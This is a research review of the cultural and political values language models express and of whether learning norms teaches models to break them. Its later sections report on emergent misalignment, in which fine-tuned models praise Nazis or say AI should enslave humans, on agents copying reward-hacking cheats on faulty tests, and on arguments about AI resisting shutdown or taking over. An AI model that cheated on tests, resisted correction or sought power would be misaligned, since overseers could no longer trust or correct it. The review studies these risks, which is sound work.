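Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared eight models with the populations of 66 countries on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 for the United States, 0.82 for China, and 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar.

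Some countries are nearer the middle of world opinion than others, so almost any set of answers will look closer to them. To check for this, Liu and colleagues also scored the average of all the countries' answers against each country. DeepSeek-R1 was about as close to the United States as this average was, so its high American score is weak evidence of an American bias. It was closer than the average to some developed countries and further from most others, especially developing ones such as Libya. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia had looked surprisingly close to the model, but it was further from them than the average was.

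Liu and colleagues also compared the models with three successive waves of the survey. The models matched the most recent wave best, so the old text in their training data doesn't seem to have tied them to old opinions, at least on the 75 questions that all three waves shared.

These scores have a weakness because Liu and colleagues asked the models to state percentages. A model might do this well because it estimates public opinion well, regardless of what it would tell a user who asked for its view. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) showed how much this matters in *Emulate or Estimate?*, which tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 of Pew's questions about economics. In one test, the model stated the percentages. In the other, it answered many times as an individual in an interview, and the researchers added up the answers. They measured the error as the share of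 answers that would have to change to match the real survey, averaged over the American public and six groups within it.

| Model | Error when stating percentages | Error when answering as individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| An even split between the options | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Post-training made this model better at describing public opinion and much worse at reproducing it. The post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups, such as Democrats and Protestants, to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. The Anthropic model's exaggerated portrayal of a Russian shows the same tendency.

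The best current models can often predict how beliefs differ between groups. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of 79% to 83% of the differences between European groups, with a prediction of no difference counted as half right. Zhou and colleagues had found 57% to 70% for open models on American data. A model's ability to predict these differences doesn't show which values it expresses by default as an assistant.

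### Resemblance to Western populations

The best-known claim about models and culture is that models resemble people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT the World Values Survey, sampled 1,000 answers per question, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people (a correlation of −0.70 across 49 countries).

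The resemblance extended to a test of reasoning. A person given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard" can pair hair with beard because both belong to the same category, or hair with shampoo because they are used together. People in WEIRD societies pair words by category more often than other people do, and GPT's choices on these lists were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

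Atari and colleagues think the training text is the most likely cause. GPT's resemblance to a country correlated with the share of its people who were online (0.69), but more strongly with the country's income and level of development (0.85 for each). Rich countries tend to have more people online, more schooling and more secular values, so these correlations can't show which of these differences matters.

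Results from moral dilemmas are less clear. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) compares models' choices with about 40 million collected by the Moral Machine, a website where people around the world decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Jin and colleagues translated 460 such dilemmas into 107 languages and put them to 19 models. For each language, they calculated how often a model spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the unfit, and people of high status over people of low status. They measured misalignment as the straight-line distance between a model's six figures and people's, which can range from 0 to 2.45.

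Only three models, all from Meta's Llama 3 family, scored below 0.6, which corresponds to a difference of about 25 percentage points on each preference. GPT-4o Mini had the highest, and therefore worst, score, largely because it tended to make the same choice every time. For example, it always spared humans over pets, which raised its score because some people chose the pets, even though many of us would prefer a car that always spared the humans.

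Most models were no better aligned in widely spoken languages than in others. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a misalignment of 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. This is some evidence against the idea that models simply adopt the values of English speakers, although the number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much training text it has. The Moral Machine's players were also volunteers with internet access, who may differ less from country to country than whole populations do.

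In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) translated summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, into all 14 languages and asked people to write the moral of the story. One reader of Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, for instance, might conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those with plenty should share. Two people who shared a language wrote only slightly more similar morals than two who didn't, and the difference was of borderline statistical significance. People liked the morals that GPT-4o and Gemini wrote, often more than the human ones. But the models' morals varied much less between languages than people's did, and drew on a narrower set of widely shared values.

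### Whether asking in another language changes the values

In 2023, Durmus and colleagues found that their model's answers remained closest to those of people in the United States, Canada and some European countries even when they translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. A model that had learned each culture's values from text in that culture's language might instead have expressed Russian values when asked in Russian.

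Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, repeated the test on newer models, using 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages. Changing the language changed the models' answers noticeably, by 0.11 to 0.14 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible change, but hardly brought them closer to those of the language's speakers. The table shows how much closer each kind of prompt brought the models' answers to those of the people concerned. The starting distance was 0.31 to 0.37, and a negative number means the answers moved further away.

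| Model | Question in the local language | Also told the user's country | Also told to answer as a local | Also asked to predict a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The best result reduced the distance by only about a fifth. Three of the four models did best when asked for a prediction, which again suggests that they have learned more about a country's values than their answers reflect when they play one of its citizens. The models did better on religion and gender roles than on democracy and trust in institutions.

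Liu and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion, since using the local language brought models closer to the country in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. GPT-4's score for China, for example, rose from 0.82 to 0.85 when the questions were in Chinese. The two results probably differ because Liu and colleagues asked for percentages rather than one answer. The language of a question is a stronger hint about whose opinions to estimate when the question asks for percentages.

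The language of a question can also affect advice that has nothing obvious to do with culture. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, asked five small and medium-sized models 20 questions in six languages, on subjects such as health and business. They translated the answers into English and had another model guess which culture each one reflected. It usually picked the culture associated with the language of the question. This doesn't show that the values changed, because an answer can use Indian examples and still recommend what an American would.

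Describing a country's values to a model doesn't help much either. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found that a paragraph about a country's values barely changed models' answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas. They had more success with a small imaginary panel for each country: a young person, a middle-aged person, an older person and a typical citizen. Shifting the model's answers towards the panel's average, with some further corrections, reduced misalignment by 10% to 24% in six of seven models.

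### Partisan lean and the opinions of reward models

OpenAI has retired the models that Santurkar and colleagues studied, so the study's scores for liberals and conservatives don't describe the assistants people use now. Later research gives less direct evidence about assistants' politics. An assistant could share the leftward tilt that Ceron and colleagues found in training data and still give balanced summaries like those that Tam found. It might pick the liberal option when a questionnaire forces a choice but answer even-handedly when a user asks about Medicare.

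*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) tested seven open reward models on questions from OpinionQA. Reward models don't answer questions, so Yang had each one score every possible answer and converted the scores into shares with the same exponential formula that Bradley and Terry used. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, although one would expect liberal opinions if human feedback pushes assistants to the left. The models also matched people on low incomes fairly well, but matched people with strong political views at either end badly. Prompting the models to favour a particular group's opinions did not improve the match.

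This is nearly the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found for text-davinci-003. One explanation is that reward models inherit values from their base models, as Christian and colleagues showed, and the base models in OpinionQA were also closest to people on low incomes. The other is that the reward models spread their scores fairly evenly over the options. That would make them look most like whichever groups are most divided, and people with strong political views are probably among the least divided. The seven reward models ranked the groups in similar orders (an average correlation of 0.67), as we would expect under either explanation, so these results don't show that reward models favour Southern opinions.

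### Telling the causes apart

A model's lean toward certain values could come from the corpus, from the annotators who judged or wrote answers, from a company's policy on what its assistant should say, or from the way researchers measured it. Most comparisons change several of these at once.

| Comparison | What changes | What it can tell us |
|---|---|---|
| Waight and colleagues' extra training on state media | The pretraining text | Whether text alone can shift answers |
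| Grief-Albert and colleagues' base and post-trained pairs | All of post-training | The joint effect of annotators, policy and example answers |
| Durmus and colleagues' models with more or less RLHF | The amount of feedback training | Whether more feedback adds to a lean |
| Jin and colleagues' models with refusals suppressed | The tendency to refuse | The effect of one kind of policy |
| One model that states percentages and also answers as individuals | The method of measurement | The effect of measurement |
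| DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 | Nearly everything | Very little about causes |

The evidence that the corpus affects the values models express is the strongest, because Waight and colleagues changed the training text and the answers changed. The evidence about annotators is mostly circumstantial. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resembled the annotators described in an OpenAI paper, many of whom were young and had degrees, but OpenAI did not disclose who had worked on its commercial models. The tuned models matched people over 65 poorly, but so did the base models, whose answers no annotator had judged. The poor match therefore does not confirm that annotators influenced the tuned models, even though almost none of the annotators in that paper were over 65.

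Most of Durmus and colleagues' annotators were North American, so if annotators shaped whose opinions the model expressed, more RLHF should have made its answers more American. The researchers were surprised to find that the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. This fits with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that the two answers in a typical preference pair express nearly the same values. A cleaner test would be to train copies of one base model under identical instructions, one with annotators from Lagos, say, and another with annotators from Stockholm.

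Company policy is hard to study from outside, but researchers can test the effect of refusals by suppressing them. When Jin and colleagues did this in four open models, the models' answers to the dilemmas moved closer to people's. The developers' caution had therefore contributed to the misalignment, whether or not they intended it to. A written policy can also have less effect than expected. The principles Anthropic used to train the model in Durmus and colleagues' study encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, but its answers were still among the closest to American ones.

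Measurement can create a lean or hide one. Williams and colleagues point out that the World Values Survey grew out of a European project and has Western assumptions built into its questions, so even a model that matched its results perfectly would not match a neutral standard. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models, several of them Russian, 225 dilemmas in which both options were defensible. Scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale depending on the topic and the role the model was playing, but the order of the models stayed much the same, including when 11 of them answered in Russian. Such a test can therefore show that one company's model is more secular than another's, but not whether either is as secular as a typical Russian, because no people have taken it.

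### Which values dominate

Some people say that models express "the dominant values", which could mean the values of most of the text, of the developer or of the annotators. These overlap for the model that Durmus and colleagues tested, because most of its pretraining text was in English, its annotators were mostly North American and its developer is in California, so nobody could tell from its answers which of the three mattered.

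DeepSeek-R1's developer is Chinese, but the model's answers were closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's. This counts against the idea that a model takes on the values of its developer's country, though a company's staff may not think like the average citizen. Training on English text could explain the result, but so could American opinion being closer to the world average than Chinese opinion is.

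On questions the developer hasn't particularly thought about, a finished model seems most likely to express the values in its training text, narrowed by post-training. The developer has more influence over whether the assistant takes a side at all, and on subjects it cares about, it can train the assistant to give almost any answer. Annotators probably have less influence than they could, because they seldom compare answers that take opposite sides.

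One company's policy can also become another model's training text, as GPT-3.5's refusals did for Bhatia and colleagues' models.

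## Whether learning a norm also teaches how to break it

Text that states a rule often also shows people breaking it. A model that learns the rule from such text also learns what breaking it looks like, and some people worry that this makes the model more dangerous. The worry combines three claims. The weakest is that a model has to represent a forbidden act to understand the prohibition. A stronger claim is that this knowledge makes it easier for somebody to get the model to perform the act. The strongest is that it makes the model more likely to perform the act even when nobody asks for it.

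A model can learn how to break a norm without becoming more likely to break it, as people can. A bank clerk who has learned to spot forged notes knows a good deal about forgery. That knowledge would be useful to a forger who corrupted her, but her training hasn't made her any more likely to forge money.

### Recognising what a rule forbids

A model can't follow a rule against insults unless it can tell an insult from a joke. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic text helps with this. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus enough text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up between 0% and 25% of the total.

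Models trained on more 4chan text recognised toxic language better. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the internal state at many points in the network. On average, the classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none. But the number of points with especially high accuracy grew more noticeably, and those are the best places to intervene to change the model's behaviour without damaging anything else.

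A smaller experiment suggests why. Networks have to store more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept,

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)| over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1 in the network's internal space. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it shares one completely. They trained tiny networks with 4 dimensions on 12 patterns, for which the average entanglement can't fall below 0.43. A pattern that was rare in the training data was badly entangled with others, and became much less so as they added examples of it. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen little of it will store it partly on top of unrelated concepts.

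The claim about understanding is therefore true, but as a matter of degree. The classifiers worked almost as well on the model trained only on C4, so filtering had made that model's representation of toxicity slightly less distinct but had not removed it. Filtering can be more effective against specialised technical knowledge, according to earlier research that *Alignment Pretraining* cites. Insults and lies are too common in ordinary text for filtering to work as well on them.

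### Toxic text and how easily developers can correct it

The models that had learned more about toxicity also produced more of it, as frequency matching would predict, but they responded better to correction. The table compares a model trained on no 4chan text with one trained on 10% 4chan text, using two sets of prompts. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more toxic output.

| Correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
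|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Steering means pushing the network's internal state away from toxicity while it generates text. Strong steering makes the comparison too favorable to the 10% model, because it degraded that model more. The 10% model's average loss on ordinary text rose from 2.62 to 3.23 nats, while the loss of the model without 4chan text rose from 2.60 to 2.88. Weak steering gives a fairer comparison, since it raised the loss by only 0.03 nats in both models.

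The benefit shrank beyond 10%, as toxicity under steering began to rise again, although it stayed below that of the model trained only on C4. The best share could be quite different for a larger model. The toxicity scores also come from an automatic rating of language, which might give a politely worded defence of slavery a low score.

### The Waluigi effect

In 2023, Cleo Nardo argued on the forum LessWrong that training a model to have a good trait makes it *easier* to get the opposite trait out of it. Nardo called this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games. One reason Nardo gave is that rules tend to appear where people have done what the rules forbid. A forum with a banner forbidding political arguments has probably had some, so a model should predict more of them there than on a forum without the banner. Another reason is that stories with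 a hero tend to have a villain too.

The more general part is that an opposite is cheap to specify. One can measure the cost of a character X in bits as

S(X) = −log₂ P(X)

where P(X) is the probability that the model gives to that character. Suppose one character in a million is a village treasurer with particular habits, a particular way of talking and a record of balanced books. Specifying him takes about 20 bits. If one in 32 such treasurers is secretly an embezzler, then the embezzler costs 25 bits from scratch, but only 5 more once a prompt has established everything else about him. Most of the work goes into describing the man, and very little into making him a thief.

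A careful embezzler behaves much like an honest treasurer, so good behaviour is only weak evidence that a treasurer is honest, while a single theft shows that he isn't. Nardo conjectured from this that a model playing a good character would tend to switch to playing the opposite character and not switch back.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that the embezzler has become more probable relative to the honest treasurer. If a description leaves 5 bits needed to specify the embezzler, it leaves 0.05 bits for the honest treasurer, who is still 31 times more probable. Training can then improve those odds. If an impostor would give himself away in 1% of conversations, a thousand examples without a slip make him about 23,000 times less probable relative to someone who never slips. These examples don't count against an impostor who behaves perfectly throughout training. Such deception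 is a serious worry, but it would be one however the model had learned its norms.

It is also unclear what the opposite of a trait is. The opposite of a strict teacher might be a lenient, negligent or unpredictable one, and each calls for different precautions. The effect may not exist for simple traits. A model learns what rudeness is in pretraining, so training it to be polite can hardly make rudeness easier to specify. A model that starts acting like a villain may not do so permanently, because villains in human text sometimes repent. Nardo cited Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that turned hostile to users in early 2023, but one case can't show that training in friendliness caused the hostility.

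Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, derived a version of the effect mathematically. They treat a model as a pool of subagents, each with its own probabilities for every outcome o, which combine as

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × …

where the weights β add up to 1 and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a pool like this, if one subagent becomes more benevolent while the model's overall behaviour stays the same, the others have to become less benevolent to compensate. Lee and colleagues proved that, for small changes, bringing out the antagonistic subagent and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than reinforcing the benevolent one alone. This is a theorem about an idealised agent, and real training changes the overall behaviour too. Still, it agrees with Li and colleagues' results on toxicity.

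### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model then wrote flawed code in more than 80% of new tasks. It also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazi ideology and asserting that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. About 20% of the model's answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The figure was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

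The model usually still refused harmful requests, so it had not just become more compliant. By contrast, models that the researchers had trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned.

In the most informative control, the code was the same, but the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to use in a lesson. The model did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues conclude that the intent implied by the training examples matters more than their content.

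The mixture formula gives a simple version of this explanation. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to the assistant being a helpful character and 1% to it being a malicious one. The helpful character might accidentally leave a serious flaw in 2% of its answers, and the malicious one might leave a flaw in 80%. After one flawed answer, the probability of the malicious character rises to 29%, and after two it is 94%. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters might supply it 90% of the time, so the probability of the malicious one would stay at 1%. Real fine-tuning follows the formula much less neatly, as the 20% figure shows. But the example shows why the same code could teach a model different things depending on whether the user asked for the flaw, especially if post-training works by selecting a persona.

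The malicious character seems to come from pretraining. Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model, at a higher rate than in the assistant built from it, although they warn that the rates are hard to compare. Learning to cheat can have the same effect as training on insecure code. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe work at Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning then misbehaved on unrelated tasks.

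Even harmless training examples can cause some emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. This is hard to explain if the misalignment comes from the model inferring malice from its examples, though Tan and colleagues suggest that it perceives malice even in these. Another possibility is that any unusual answer makes the model less likely to act as its normal assistant character, and that many of the alternative characters are unpleasant. If so, training a model on the sincere views of a small minority might also change its behavior in other areas.

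### Why saying that a bad act was requested makes a difference

Tan and colleagues turned the educational control into a technique they call inoculation prompting. During fine-tuning, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then test the model without that instruction.

In their simplest example, they trained a model on answers to mathematics problems written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picks up both habits. When each training example came with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, the model later spoke Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When they added the instruction to only the Spanish half, it reliably spoke French. So when training data is contradictory, labeling one side of the conflict can leave the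 other side as the default.

The same approach worked against emergent misalignment. A single general instruction that described the assistant as malicious greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, cheating or unpopular tastes, though the models still learned the narrow habit in each case.

Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the bad answer less surprising. If a model gives an answer a probability of 1%, the penalty is 4.6 nats, and training pushes hard to change the model. If an instruction has already raised the probability to 60%, the penalty is 0.5 nats, and there is much less pressure to change the model's behaviour in general. In support of this, an instruction that described the unwanted behaviour worked, while a nearly identical one that left it out did not.

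Some of the bad behaviour remains, tied to the context in which it was learned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated models can look well aligned on standard tests and still misbehave under some instructions. Adding harmless data, or fine-tuning on it afterwards, leaves similar misbehaviour. The instructions that trigger it need not ask for it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that an instruction has a stronger effect the closer it brings the network's internal state to the one it had in training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), where an invented word marked the bad context, even a sentence that *denied* being in that context often raised misbehaviour, apparently because the network had learned to react more to the word than to the sentence's meaning.

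### Whether good conduct spreads as well

If training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave worse in general, training it on good behaviour might make it behave better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They then compared the result with a model that had received the same amount of ordinary training.

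The new model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests and significantly worse on three, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. In a stricter version of the experiment, all the added conversations were about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests about other subjects. On one set of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The conversations alone did not cause the improvement, since rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations produced no significant gains on the tests the team checked.

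Some of the gain comes from the new model refusing more often. On the alignment tests, it refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model. In everyday chat, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only cases where neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

They also came close to testing the Waluigi effect directly. If reinforcing a good trait made its opposite easier to bring out, the new model should have been easier to push into a bad role. They told both models to act as a careless and misleading medical adviser, and measured their average scores on five health tests. The ordinary model's score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the new model's fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models improved by about the same amount when told to act as a careful adviser, so the new model had not stopped responding to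 roles.

The new model also degraded less after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, while the comparison model's fell by 0.36. But in this experiment the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so any long course of reinforcement learning might have helped as much.

Whether knowledge makes a forbidden act easier to elicit seems to depend on how the model acquired it. Broad exposure in pretraining made little difference in the one experiment here that measured it. When Li and colleagues attacked their models with automatically generated jailbreaks, 80% of the attacks succeeded on the model trained only on clean text and 82% on the model trained with 10% 4chan text. After strong steering, the attacks succeeded less often on the 4chan model (38.5%) than on the clean one (46%). Training a model to perform the act is more dangerous,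 because a context that resembles the training can bring the behavior back. The medical adviser test is evidence against the idea that teaching a virtue makes the matching vice easier to elicit, though it covers only one company's models and a few roles.

### Stories about how AI behaves

Pretraining text contains many stories and warnings about AI systems that lie, seize power or resist being switched off. A model that will later play an AI assistant could take these as evidence of how such a character behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text's content about AI.

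They wrote 4,174 questions that each offered an AI two courses of action. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. For 2,671 of the questions, they generated thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation, with one set in which it behaves well and another in which it behaves badly. Either set made up about 1% of the training text. They held back the remaining questions to see whether any effect would carry over to them. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

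| Pretraining text | Questions with matching stories | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary discussion of AI seems to make a model somewhat worse, since filtering it out helped. But the added stories of bad AI had only a small effect on the questions they matched and none on the others. Guessing would give 50%, so even the 51% figure doesn't show a preference for misbehaviour. Stories of good AI had a far larger effect, which carried over to questions they didn't match.

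In many of the good stories, the AI considers a misaligned action and then decides against it. The model trained on these stories had therefore read many descriptions of an AI considering misaligned actions, but it misbehaved much less often than the model trained on filtered data, which contained almost nothing about AI.

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on stories of good AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the one pretrained on ordinary text chose it 34% of the time. Surprisingly, the model pretrained on stories of bad AI chose it less often than the one pretrained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier to find and remove in post-training, as in Li and colleagues' experiment. But adding such stories near the end of pretraining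 could produce a lasting increase in misalignment.

Stories about good AI did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. The models were also small, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two described actions is very different from behaving well during a real task when there is an incentive to misbehave.

### Stated and practised norms

Stated norms and practised ones often conflict in human text. Psychologists have found that people tend to copy what others do, and that they take a rule less seriously after seeing someone break it with approval. AI agents can behave similarly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault. It could also cheat, against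 its instructions, by writing code just to pass the test.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could read a record of what its teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated, compared with 94% when it contained a cheat marked as accepted, although the instructions still forbade cheating. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the agents had learned from a few lines of context which norm was followed in practice.

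One explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. Among agents working alone, with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when told in an extra sentence that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. Another explanation is that a teammate's cheat shows the agent a method that works. Approval can't fully explain the copying, because 68% of agents still copied a cheat when the record showed that an audit had overturned its acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 34% of the agents who saw the rejected work still cheated.

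Restating the rule reduced cheating, but much less once the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label and 82% if it was marked as accepted. The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. The figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, so most of the effect lasted only as long as the conversation.

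The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case at Google DeepMind. Of 100 agents told not to cheat, 14 did, and the cheating spread through a shared library of accepted work. The technology site tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents objected, for example by warning the others or filing complaints, but had no way to stop it.

Not every model follows the practised norm. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Training probably explains some of this, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. It is also unclear how much of the copying comes from human text. Models may have learned to conform from the people they imitate, but preference training also rewards them for pleasing whoever judges their work, and Vaid's experiments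 don't separate these two influences.

How a passage treats a forbidden act seems to matter more than whether it mentions the act, so the claim that learning about the act makes it more likely by default is too simple. Examples of the act without comment can make it more likely, as 4chan text did in the models that nobody had corrected. Evidence that others commit the act and get away with it can have a much larger effect, at least within a conversation. But text in which a character considers the act and rejects it made models behave better than text that left the subject out. None of these experiments ran the direct test for an ordinary human norm, which would be to pretrain one model on reports that condemn a set of thefts and another on the thieves' boasts about the same thefts.

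## Whether moral disagreement matters for avoiding catastrophe

People who disagree about taxes and abortion mostly agree that nobody should kill everyone or seize control of the world. If the aim is just to avoid catastrophe, an AI may need to learn only the moral rules that nearly all human groups share. Moral disagreement in the training text would then affect a model's answers to questions about topics like divorce, but not whether the model is dangerous.

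This argument has some force because how a model handles disagreement hardly matters when the text barely disagrees. If 99.9% of the passages about an act condemn it, a model will condemn it almost every time, whether it matches frequencies, averages opinions or adopts the dominant one. A model that imitates personas is the exception, since it can still imitate the rare speaker who approves. But the argument works only if a consensus core exists and covers the acts that could cause a catastrophe.

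### What nearly every society approves of

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for shared rules in anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies around the world. They started from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory to derive seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property. They predicted that every society would consider all seven good.

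The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs on moral subjects and noted each time a paragraph presented one of the seven behaviours as good or bad. The behaviour was presented as good in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from the Chuuk, a people of Micronesia, among whom stealing openly could be admired because it showed that the thief feared nobody. But seven other paragraphs showed the Chuuk approving of respect for property.

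The result is impressive, but some of the apparent unanimity comes from missing evidence. Curry and colleagues found evidence for an average of only 4.4 of the seven behaviours per society. They also counted a mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval.

A bigger problem for the argument about catastrophe is that the study did not test a rule against mass killing or seizing power. Most of the seven behaviours concern how people treat members of their own group. The examples of good conduct include going to war to defend the group and taking revenge for an injury, and the rule against stealing applies "from your group at least". Earlier research summarised in the study suggests that loyalty weakens with distance. Loyalty to the local community was moderate or high in 77 of 83 societies, but loyalty to the wider society was moderate or high in only 60 of 84. Deference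 to superiors could even help someone seize power.

The study's supplement describes earlier research that comes closer to a list of shared prohibitions. People in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia broadly agreed on how much to tolerate various antisocial acts and how severely to punish them. But six countries are a small sample, and ordinary crimes are very different from a takeover of the world.

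Probably no living moral tradition approves of killing everyone. Anthropological evidence supports the narrower claim that people everywhere value cooperation with those they consider part of their group. An AI that learned this rule from human text would also have to learn who belongs to the group.

### Refusing to go rogue

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing shortly before he joined Anthropic, argues that safety may require even less agreement. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They expect current training methods to produce AI systems with strange, inhuman motives, and those systems to destroy humanity once they are powerful enough.

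Carlsmith thinks an AI's motives may well be strange. But he argues that they would have to be exactly right only in what Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign" AI, one that people would trust to shape the entire future without further correction. Carlsmith would rather build AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown, resisting changes to their values or taking over the world.

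The proposal depends on distinguishing between caring about outcomes and caring about actions. An AI with the goal of minimizing lies in the world might tell one lie now to prevent five later. If it instead refused to lie, it would not tell that one lie, even to prevent the other five. Similarly, an AI could refuse to seize power without having any view of what the world should be like in a thousand years, so people with opposite views about that could all accept the refusal.

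Agreement on ultimate ends would not be enough for safety. Carlsmith points out that the usual argument for expecting an AI takeover also applies to an AI with perfect values. If such an AI could easily take control, it would have a reason to, because people might otherwise make worse use of the future.

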